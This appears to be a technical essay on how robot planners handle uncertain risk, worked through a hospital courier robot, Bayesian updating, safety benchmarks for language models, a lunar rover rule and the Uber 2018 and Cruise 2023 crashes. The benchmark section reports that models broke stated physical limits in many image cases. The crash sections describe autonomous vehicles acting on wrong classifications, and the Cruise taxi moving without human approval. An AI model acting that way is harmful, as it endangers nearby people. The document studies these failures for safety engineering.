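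The proof holds for any amount of data, but the false statement may be trivial. With any sensor, "the person is not within a millimetre of this point" will get a high probability, even for the point where the person is standing, and nobody would act on it. Balch and colleagues accept that engineers have to check in each application whether the affected statements matter. "The robot will not touch this person" matters, and it is affected if the estimate of the person's position is vague enough, but not if the person is in plain view and the courier can locate them to within about 10 cm.

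A Bayesian would object that 0.46% is the right answer given the information, because somebody who could be almost anywhere in a patch 20 m across is unlikely to be exactly where the robot would hit them. If people's real positions follow the distribution that the planner assumes, about 1 in 220 encounters with this score will end in contact, and a robot that stopped for all of them would nearly always stop unnecessarily. Balch and colleagues reply that the calculation gives a low score to every such encounter, including all the real collisions, so it cannot distinguish the collisions from the rest. Both claims are true, because when collisions are rare, nearly all "safe" ratings can be right even if every real collision is also rated safe.

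The Bayesian defence also needs the right starting assumptions. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that the standard satellite calculation assumes a flat prior, meaning that every position was equally likely before the measurement. But people in a corridor cannot be inside the walls. If the corridor is 2.4 m wide and the estimate puts the person 2 m straight ahead, excluding positions beyond the walls raises the probability of contact from 0.46% to about 2.4%, and the courier would stop. The problem returns when the error is large enough, since an error of 20 m along the corridor would lower the probability to about 0.65%.

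I don't think the courier's designer has to settle the dispute, because a vague estimate is mostly a reason for the robot to look again. A POMDP planner can calculate that slowing down for another reading takes a second and removes most of the doubt. Balch and colleagues likewise expect prudent satellite operators with several days' warning to gather more data before moving anything. A robot that only compares a single number with a fixed limit has no reason to look again, because it treats 0.46% from a vague estimate the same as 0.46% from a precise one.

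### When uncertainty blocks every path

Balch and colleagues propose checking whether the data rule out a collision instead of estimating its probability. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence, and moves a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. They calculate that using ellipsoids four standard deviations in radius caps the rate of collisions at 0.227%, provided that the errors are Gaussian and unbiased.

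For the courier, a circle that contains the person's true position with 99% confidence has a radius of 3.03σ. The clearance the robot needs is that radius plus the contact distance of 0.5 m. With an error (σ) of 10 cm, it needs 0.8 m and can drive past someone estimated to be 2 m away. With an error of 0.5 m, it needs 2.02 m, which is 2 cm more than it has, so it must stop even though the computed probability of contact was only 0.06%. With an error of 5 m, it would need 15.7 m and could not move at all in most hospital corridors.

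This is the freezing robot problem again, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls one of its causes an "uncertainty explosion", in which the regions that each nearby person might occupy grow with every second of prediction until together they cover every way forward. More accurate predictions help but don't solve the problem. In a dense crowd, gaps open when people make room for the robot. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed misses these gaps, so it may find no way through even if it predicts every path exactly. It needs a model of how people and the robot avoid each other jointly, and then it depends on people actually stepping aside.

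Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead developed *Frozone*, which predicts where pedestrians will hem the robot in and steers it around that zone early. They report that it reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios, compared with earlier methods.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) traces both freezing and dilution to planners whose estimates are vaguer than they need to be, and tests this connection in a simulated corridor. The courier example shows how one rule can produce both failures. Under the 1% limit, the courier would stop for a person estimated to be 2 m away if the error were between about 0.8 m and 3.2 m, but drive on if it were larger. Assuming a slightly larger error to be cautious could therefore make the robot drive on instead of stopping.

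### Sets of probabilities and lists of outcomes

A designer who doesn't know a probability can give the planner a range instead. The region rule already does this crudely. If the 99% circle stays clear of the robot, the probability of contact is between 0 and 1%. If the circle overlaps the robot, the range is 0 to 100%, which means the probability is unknown. A single probability can't express this, because lowering the probability of contact raises the probability of no contact by the same amount.

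With a set 𝒫 of possible probability distributions, the usual rule is to choose the action whose worst case is least bad:

min over a of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E<sub>P</sub>[cost of a] ]

(Coherent risk measures, a family of scores for uncertain costs, are worst cases over a set in exactly this sense.)

Suppose the hospital allows at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of a strike per delivery. With a single estimate of 1% for a person behind the doorway, full speed gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a strike and is allowed. If the 1% comes from only 200 checks of the room, the worst case is 3.6%, which raises the chance of a strike to 1 in 2,800, so the courier must pass slowly. After 2,000 checks, the worst case is 1.5%, which gives about 1 in 6,500, and full speed is allowed again. The extra checks save 15 seconds on every delivery, so the hospital can calculate their value. With no data at all, the worst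 case is that someone is always there. Even a slow pass then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a strike, so the courier must take the detour.

The answer depends heavily on where the set of probabilities ends. A 95% interval leaves out some possibilities, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 95%. Worst-case assumptions also compound. If the chance of striking a person who is there could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the planner multiplies 2% by the upper limit on the chance that someone is there. It gets 1 in 1,400, although it is unlikely that both chances are that high. Over a long chain of events, this can bring back the freezing problem.

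Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, plan without probabilities. For each action, the designer lists an intended outcome and any other foreseeable outcomes. The planner counts only the intended outcome as progress towards the goal, but allows an action only if every listed outcome is safe. In one example, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid whose outer squares are unsafe, perhaps because there are stairs. A move to the right may drift into a neighbouring row. The planner allows this move from the starting square in the middle row, where any drift is harmless, but not from a row beside the edge. Many squares have no safe action, and the planner finds no policy unless the designer excludes those squares by assumption.

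This method suits harms that a robot can avoid completely. For instance, Vermaelen and Holvoet's factory robot carries a conveyor belt on its back, and the planner can ensure that it never drives down the corridor with the belt running. The method works less well for the blind doorway. If the designer lists a strike for every route, the courier stays parked, but if the designer leaves it off, the planner treats it as impossible. The designer therefore still has to judge how unlikely a harm must be before leaving it off the list. Vermaelen and Holvoet recommend an MDP wherever accurate probabilities exist.

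### Hazards missing from the model

Probability ranges and hazard lists both depend on somebody having thought of the hazard. If a planner assigns zero probability to a hazard involving the oxygen tube, that probability will stay at zero whatever the sensors report, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor based on the new evidence.

ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise although nothing has broken, because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can redesign the system to handle the hazardous scenarios they know about, but they have to search for the unknown ones, often called "unknown unsafe" scenarios, using methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation.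 Under the standard, developers should show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to show that they have found every hazard.

Engineers can't count unknown scenarios directly, but they can use a robot's log to estimate how likely it is to meet one. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of event each occur once in the courier's first 10,000 passes, about 1 pass in 830 should involve a new kind of event. The estimate depends on how finely the log sorts events into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

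A robot can also watch for unfamiliar input while it drives. A detector compares each camera image with the images used to train the robot's software, scores how unfamiliar it is, and slows or stops the robot if the score passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. If 1% of ordinary images trigger an alarm and the courier checks ten images a second, a 60-second delivery will produce about six false alarms. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean danger. A harmless Christmas tree in the corridor would score very high, while the oxygen tube might score low because it looks like any other cable.

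### Language and vision models as hazard spotters

Recognising the tube as a danger takes general knowledge about hospitals, and large language and vision models have some of this knowledge. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the first ASIMOV benchmark to test it (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They started from hospital injury reports and from everyday scenes filmed by robots and people, and used an image generator to add hazards to some of the scenes. The model being tested judges whether an instruction is undesirable. In one case, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions. The model that agreed most with human judgements, at 84.3%, had written safety rules in its prompt.

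A planner needs more than a yes-or-no verdict on an instruction. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, asked more detailed questions in ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios derived from US emergency-room reports, 287 generated videos of situations turning dangerous, and 164 images, each with a physical limit the robot must respect, such as a maximum load. Five people answered the questions on each written scenario and video, and the researchers dropped the cases where the answers differed too much.

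The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely injury from four choices 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on the questions closest to planning, with top scores of 74% for judging how a proposed action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the likely injury would be after it. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40% when the scenario was a video instead of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment to prevent an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a robot moving at 1 metre per second to travel 75 cm. On the images, models broke the stated physical limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which could run on the robot itself, generally scored lower.

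Other benchmarks test what an agent does about a hazard. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench as mainly a test of whether an agent refuses dangerous instructions and obeys explicit safety rules. IS-Bench gives harmless household instructions and lets the danger develop during the task, so the agent has to deal with it and still finish. This is closer to the courier's position, since "deliver this to ward 4" is a safe instruction. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, also object to tests built around rule-following and yes-or-no judgements. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks that cover a single moment and 540 that cover a longer sequence.

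Scores have risen quickly on some of these skills. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the motor control to another model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, lists these scores from DeepMind's safety chart:

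| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

DeepMind was testing its own model. A score of 93% is also low for a safety function: if all the errors were missed people, a robot would overlook 7 in every 100 people who came within a metre. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official documentation, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work such as healthcare, so a hospital courier robot could not rely on it to protect people.

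None of these scores shows whether a model can estimate how likely a harm is. The ASIMOV-2.0 questions on written scenarios ask for a category, such as "minor" or "severe". A model could answer them all correctly without being able to tell whether the injury follows in one in ten such situations or one in a million, especially as every scenario is based on a report of a real injury. DeepMind's newer ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark comes a little closer to measuring this. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it tests whether a model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that few benchmarks for AI agents in general check whether an agent signals uncertainty about decisions that are likely to fail.

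A designer could still use such a model to notice the oxygen tube, then estimate the probability of harm by counting or simulation. Until then, the tube is on the list of hazards without a probability.

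## How new evidence changes the estimate

The 1% chance of a person behind the doorway is an average over all deliveries. On any one delivery, the courier's microphones and cameras pick up evidence about that moment, and the planner can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to raise or lower the 1%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write H for "someone is behind the doorway" and E for the evidence. By the definition of conditional probability,

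P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

The same formula holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first version by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The new odds that a hazard is present are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hazard is present divided by its probability if the hazard is absent.

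Suppose the courier's microphones pick up voices, which they are 20 times more likely to do if someone is behind the door than if no one is. The initial probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 16.8%. The probability of a strike rises in proportion, to about 1.7 in 1,000 at full speed and 1.7 in 10,000 at low speed. Whether the courier should change its route depends on how its planner weighs harm against delay.

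Suppose a courier robot makes 10,000 deliveries, and someone is behind the door on 100 of them. Its microphones pick up voices in 60% of the occupied rooms and 3% of the empty ones, perhaps from a television. The robot therefore hears voices on 60 deliveries with someone there and 297 with nobody there. Even after hearing voices, it will usually find nobody, because empty rooms are so much more common.

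Silence is also evidence, and on the same figures it lowers the estimate from 1% to about 0.41%. A planner that raised its estimate when it heard voices but left it at 1% when the corridor was quiet would average about 1.6%, more than 50% above the true rate of 1%.

The calculation holds the other 1% fixed, the chance of striking a person who is there, but voices might change that too. Two people talking could be less likely to step out than one person in a hurry, or they could be saying goodbye at the door, with one about to step out. A designer with enough recordings could estimate the effect of voices on this chance separately.

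### Repeating the update

After every action, a POMDP planner predicts how the world may have changed, multiplies by the probability of the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, T the transition function, and Z the probability of observation *o* in the new state s′. The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all states.

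Suppose that in any given second, a person behind the door has a 5% chance of leaving by another exit, and if the room is empty, there is a 0.05% chance that someone arrives. One second after the voices, the microphones pick up nothing.

| Step | Person | Nobody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after the voices | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| Predict one second ahead | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| Multiply by the probability of silence (0.4 and 0.97) | 0.064 | 0.815 |
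| Rescale | 7.3% | 92.7% |

More silence would lower the estimate further, but never to zero, because someone may just have arrived. With these numbers, it levels off at about 0.03%. If the microphones failed and gave no readings, the prediction step alone would move the estimate back towards 1%, because the situation may have changed since the last reading. The gap would halve about every 13 seconds.

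An unknown position or angle has too many possible values to list. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) therefore uses a particle filter for a simulated robot arm that must push an object into a partly filled slot without knowing exactly where the slot is. Each particle is a weighted guess. The controller simulates the arm's motion for each guess, multiplies the guess's weight by the probability of the latest measurement under that guess, and divides by the sum of all the new weights. When a few particles have most of the weight, the controller draws a new set.

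This method can miss rare hazards. If the courier's planner drew 100 particles from a belief that gives a 1% chance of a person in the doorway, there would be a 37% chance that none of the particles included a person, and the plan would then treat the doorway as certainly empty. The designer can avoid this by reserving some particles for the person and giving them small weights, as in importance sampling.

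### Learning the rate itself

The planner can also learn the 1% from experience, by keeping a belief about the rate *p*. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p<sup>α−1</sup> · (1 − p)<sup>β−1</sup>

If staff check the room *n* times and find somebody *k* times, the likelihood of that record is proportional to p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>. The product is another Beta distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n − k in place of β. Its mean is

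(α + k) / (α + β + n)

so α and β work like earlier counts of occupied and empty rooms. A designer who guesses 1% and trusts the guess about as much as 100 checks would set α = 1 and β = 99. If staff then find somebody on 6 of 200 checks, the estimate becomes 7/300, or 2.3%. A designer who trusted the guess as much as 1,000 checks would move only to 16/1,200, or 1.3%.

The prior matters most when the event has never happened. After 10,000 passes without a strike, the raw frequency is zero, but a flat prior (α = β = 1) gives about 1 in 10,000. Statisticians often use α = β = 0.5 instead, which gives about 1 in 20,000. Another 100,000 clean passes would shrink both estimates but leave one about twice the other, since with no strikes the estimate is nearly proportional to α. A single strike after the first 10,000 passes would bring them within a third of each other. Until then, the designer's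 choice of α accounts for a factor of two in the probability of harm, and the robot's record cannot settle it. (The flat prior also gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n, the same figure as the rule of three.)

This assumes that the rate stays the same. Suppose a clinic opens behind the door and the chance that the room is occupied rises from 1% to 10%. A planner that found someone in 20 of 2,000 old checks and 10 of 100 new ones would still estimate only 1.4%. One remedy is to multiply both counts by a factor such as 0.99 before adding each new check, which limits the planner's memory to the equivalent of about 100 checks. The same 100 new checks would then bring the estimate to about 6.7%.

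Discounting old data can push the estimate for a rare event too low, because it erodes the prior as well. If a robot starts from α = 1 and β = 99 and multiplies both counts by 0.99 at each check, its estimate falls below one in a million after 1,000 checks that find nobody. That is too few checks to justify such a low estimate. A safer version lets the counts decay towards the original prior instead of towards zero. In this example, the estimate would then settle at 0.5%.

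### Wrong inputs to a correct rule

Errors in applying Bayes' rule come from the designer's inputs, and the easiest mistake is to count one clue twice. If two microphones pick up the same voices and the planner multiplies the odds by 20 for each, the odds become 400 to 99 and the probability 80%. The correct factor for the second microphone is the likelihood ratio given what the first one recorded. If both always respond to the same sounds, that ratio is 1, and the probability stays at the 16.8% reached after the first microphone.

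Double counting can also make a robot reckless. Suppose the courier can now see into the room with its camera, which misses 1 person in 20. After the voices, one empty image multiplies the odds of 20 to 99 by 1/20 and brings the probability back to 1%. If the planner treats three empty images as independent, it calculates 0.0025%. But a person behind a curtain is missing from all three images for the same reason, so the correct probability is still about 1%, 400 times the planner's estimate.

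In *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty*, Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2026) assume that a second reading from the same viewpoint adds no information. Their planner records the viewpoints a robot has already used and leaves the belief unchanged when one is repeated. They argue that perception errors often come from fixed conditions such as lighting or an obstruction, so the robot has to move to learn more. In their example, a drone checks three forest sites for fire and gets less accurate readings from above the trees than from close by, so the planner has to choose a flight path partly for what the drone will see from it. The assumption is too strong for random sensor noise, which averages out over repeated readings. It also isn't always cautious, because the planner would ignore a second image from the same viewpoint even if a person had since moved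 out from behind a curtain.

Misstated error rates cause similar problems. The factor of 20 for voices came from dividing 60% by 3%. If a radio next door means that the microphones pick up voices 12% of the time when no one is there, the factor is only 5. The probability after hearing voices is then 4.8% rather than 16.8%, and the courier will be slower than it needs to be. An error in the camera's miss rate is more dangerous. If the designer believes that the camera misses 1 person in 1,000 when it really misses 1 in 20, one empty image lowers the planner's estimate from 16.8% to 0.02%, when the correct figure is 1%. The planner would then estimate one strike in 500,000 such passes at full speed, when the true rate would be one in 10,000.

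A hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, as with the oxygen tube that the planner's model left out. Even a tiny starting probability avoids this. Four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, raise a probability of one in a million to 14%, and a fifth raises it to 76%. Designers therefore sometimes keep a small probability for "something else". They still have to decide how likely each observation would be under "something else", which is hard when nobody knows what it is.

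### When the evidence is inconclusive

Evidence that is equally likely with or without the hazard has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. But many detectors have only two outputs and cannot report that their view is obstructed. If a door has frosted glass, the camera's software will output "no person" whether or not someone is behind it, and a planner that treats this as evidence that no one is there will speed up.

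In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulate a rover that maintains an uncrewed base on the Moon, with a language model proposing its plans. After each action, the control software uses measurements to judge whether each intended effect is verified, refuted or unverified. It records every fact about the base as true, false or undecided, and an unverified result changes even a previously known fact back to undecided. The software can use the base's inventory record, which may be wrong, as a guide to where to look for a part, but it treats neither that record nor the language model's claims as knowledge.

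The software then lets the rover try a reversible action unless one of its conditions is known to be false, but allows an irreversible action only if every condition is known to be true. In the simulation, the irreversible actions are removing a module from a live power unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks it in place. When the language model proposes one of these with a condition still undecided, the software finds the set of observations that will settle the question using the fewest resources, and has the rover make them first. Some observations have deadlines. For example, permission from Earth takes about 308 seconds to arrive, so the rover has to request it before Earth drops below the horizon. If the question can't be settled in time, the rover holds off.

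Huang and colleagues compared this mixed rule with two uniform ones taken from earlier planners. Under the cautious rule, from the K-replanner, the robot must verify an action's conditions before taking it. Under the permissive rule, from FF-Replan, the robot may take any action whose conditions it does not know to be false. With accurate sensors, neither the mixed rule nor the cautious rule led to a hazardous action in 21,000 quick trials in a simplified world, while the permissive rule led to one in about 7% of trials. Huang and colleagues replayed the 2,033 trials in which the permissive rule did so. In 1,405 of them, the robot had never checked the false condition. In another 616, nearly a third, it had checked but acted despite an inconclusive result.

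The paper proves that the rule cannot fail if the sensors are right, so the result of zero hazardous actions is not very surprising. The results for faulty sensors and for the time the caution takes are more informative. With up to 2% of readings wrong, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials. There were 2 in 1,000 trials at 5%, and 4 in 1,000 at 10%. In the detailed physics simulation, the rover's readings were wrong 0.72% of the time. But the quick trials drew these errors independently, and a shadow that spoiled two readings at once would cause the double-counting problem again.

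In the physics simulation, the language model or the experimenters proposed an irreversible action too early 23 times under the mixed rule, and the software stopped all 23. Under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, 8 of which were hazardous. The typical check, reading a serial plate, took 5.7 seconds. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission under the mixed rule, and 1.50 times as long under the cautious rule. These times exclude the language model's computing, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under the mixed rule.

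This rule would not work unchanged for the courier robot. Because striking someone is irreversible, the robot would have to verify that the room is empty before entering. It can never do that from the corridor, so it would wait at the doorway indefinitely. It needs a rule based on probability for when to look and when it has looked enough.

### When looking first is worth the delay

Looking is worthwhile if it could change what the robot does and the expected saving exceeds the cost of the look. If the planner already puts harm and delay into one cost, the condition is

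min<sub>a</sub> E[cost of a] − Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o) · min<sub>a</sub> E[cost of a | o] > cost of looking

The first term is the expected loss from the best action now. The second is the average expected loss if the robot first sees observation *o* and then picks the best action for it. Looking has no value if the robot would choose the same action whatever it saw, or if its view is too obscured to be informative.

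For the courier, suppose that stopping to look takes 5 seconds and that the camera misses 1 person in 20 but never reports someone who isn't there. If it detects a person, the courier waits 30 seconds for them to come out and then passes safely. If it detects nobody, the courier passes at full speed. After hearing voices, the choices are:

| Plan | Average time | Probability of a strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
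| Pass at full speed | 60 s | 17 in 10,000 |
| Pass slowly | 75 s | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| Look, then decide | 70 s | 0.8 in 10,000 |

Looking first is faster than the slow pass and less likely to result in a strike, so the designer can prefer it without knowing how bad a strike is compared with a delay. If the robot hears no voices, looking first would take about 65 seconds on average, 5 seconds longer than passing at full speed, and would cut the probability of a strike from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. Whether the lower risk is worth the extra time then depends on how the hospital values the two.

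The time a robot spends on an observation includes the time it takes to get into position. On one of the lunar deliveries, the rover needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but the language model had already made it pick up the cargo. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took more than eight minutes, although the reading itself takes 5.7 seconds. A planner that looked ahead would have had the rover read the plate before picking up the cargo.

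Gathering more evidence can be the wrong choice when the danger grows while the robot waits. A self-driving car about to hit somebody may have no time to confirm what its sensors have detected.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

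| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
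| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object of type "other" as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

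Discarding an object's movement history returns the estimate to the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object starts with a 1% chance of crossing the road, and that each half-second of sideways movement is three times as likely if it is crossing as if it is not. Five such readings raise the probability to 71%. If the software starts again after every reading, the probability never gets above 3%. Steady movement across the road is evidence of a crossing however the software classifies the object, so a planner should keep the track and treat the object's type as uncertain too.

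When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the system could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. By then it could no longer have avoided the pedestrian within its braking limits. It could still have slowed down before hitting her, but its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to reduce the speed of impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture, so the discarded tracking history was one cause among several.

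Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. In a simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and it covered only the case that Uber's engineers had most reason to fix.

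### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the timeline from two investigations Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

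Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), but Koopman's timeline shows that it later lost track of her. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The software lost track of her less than a second after that first impact and recognised her only intermittently from then on. The taxi would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

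After the impact, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which its normal response was to pull out of traffic. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. A person trapped under the car would have explained why a pedestrian had just vanished from the tracker a few feet away, why something had hit the front bumper, and why a camera showed her legs at the side of the car throughout. Two seconds after the car started moving, a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting it. The software treated this as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car, without recognising that anyone was there. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

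The taxi wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, then acted as if that were certain. Even if a side impact had been 95% likely, a 5% chance of a person under the car would have been a good reason to stay still. A stopped car can itself be hit, but this one would have needed to wait only briefly. Remote staff had live video and sound within five seconds of the impact, roughly three seconds after the taxi first stopped, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto its hood. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed their approval before moving.

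Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of the driverless software and said that an update would have kept the taxi stationary. Cruise estimated from old driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet could drive for years before recording a case of a person ending up under the car, so designers have to put that possibility into the model themselves.

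## Putting harm and task into one score

When the courier hears voices, stopping to look is an easy choice, because it is both faster and safer than passing slowly. Most of the courier's choices give up time for safety. A planner can settle them by putting a price on harm, which is the amount of task cost it treats as equal to one harm. Each option then gets a score,

score = delivery time + P(strike) × price of a strike

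and the planner picks the option with the lowest one.

Suppose the courier counts a strike as 1 million seconds of delay, or about 11.6 days. Full speed scores 60 + 100 = 160, the slow pass 75 + 10 = 85, and the detour 180 + 1 = 181, so the courier chooses the slow pass, which has the lowest score.

The planner would choose full speed if each strike were weighted as equal to less than about 167,000 seconds of delay. Slowing down adds 15 seconds and prevents 9 strikes in 100,000 passes, and 15 / 0.00009 is about 167,000. By the same reasoning, the planner would choose the detour if the weight were above about 11.7 million seconds (105 / 0.000009). The slow pass is best over a seventyfold range of weights, so the designer doesn't need to know the weight very precisely.

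Parking has no delivery time, so the designer must also set a penalty for a missed delivery. If that penalty equals an hour's delay, parking scores better than the detour only when the penalty for a strike is more than 3.4 billion seconds of delay, or about 108 years.

New evidence can change the choice even when the weight given to harm stays the same. After the courier hears the voices, the probability of a person is 16.8% and the slow pass scores 243. The detour avoids the doorway, so its score stays at 181, and the courier takes it because lower is better. The detour becomes the better choice once the probability of a person reaches 10.6%. But the courier could also look first. That would score about 154 if it passed at full speed after seeing nobody, and about 91 if it passed slowly, so a planner that considered only the four original options would make an unnecessary detour.

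### Where the price comes from

A designer can convert the penalty for harm from seconds into money. If an hour of delay costs the hospital $20, a penalty of 1 million seconds is about $5,600, and the 11.7 million seconds at which the robot switches to the detour is about $65,000.

Governments often use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safer road is worth building. Economists estimate it from how much money people accept in return for small increases in their own risk of death. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Among 10,000 such workers, one additional death is expected each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use roughly that value or somewhat higher ones.

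The courier's choice depends on how often a strike would kill. If each death is valued at $10 million and only deaths count, a strike that kills 1 time in 1,000 costs $10,000, or 1.8 million seconds, and the courier passes slowly. If a strike kills 1 time in 100, it costs $100,000 and the courier takes the detour. The choice changes at about 1 in 150. A hospital would have trouble measuring that fraction because it would need hundreds of strikes.

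Insurance payouts are another source, but they measure what an injury costs the robot's owner, which may be much less than the harm to the injured person. A designer could also infer the weight to give a strike from how people behave. Somebody who slows down at the doorway but does not take the detour acts as if a strike were as bad as a delay of between 167,000 and 11.7 million seconds. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a robot's whole attitude to risk from people this way. But a porter pushing a trolley doesn't know whether the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the porter's choice may reflect habit more than a judgment of how bad a collision would be.

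### Objections to pricing an injury

A faster courier saves the hospital time, but the person behind the door bears the risk. Workers who take extra pay for a dangerous job have agreed to the exchange, at least in principle, but a visitor stepping out of a room has not.

Giving harm a finite weight also allows many tiny gains to outweigh a serious injury. If one strike counts as much as 1 million seconds, saving two seconds on each of a million deliveries would justify an extra strike. A finite weight cannot guarantee that safety always ranks first, so it cannot express the view that no amount of saved time justifies an injury.

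The estimates also raise a fairness problem. Richer people usually demand more money to accept the same risk, so a planner that used local estimates would drive a robot faster in a poor district's hospital than in a rich district's. Governments generally avoid this by using one value for everybody.

None of this avoids weighing harm against the task, however. A hospital that programs its courier always to pass slowly has accepted a weight for harm somewhere in the seventyfold range, even if nobody there has calculated it. A limit on the probability of a strike also implies a weight, called its Lagrange multiplier. Stating the number at least lets staff and patients dispute it.

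### A planner that counts everyone's risk

The courier's score covers injury to one person. A car in traffic changes the risks to several people, so its designer also has to decide how to combine those risks. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an early planner that combines them explicitly. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

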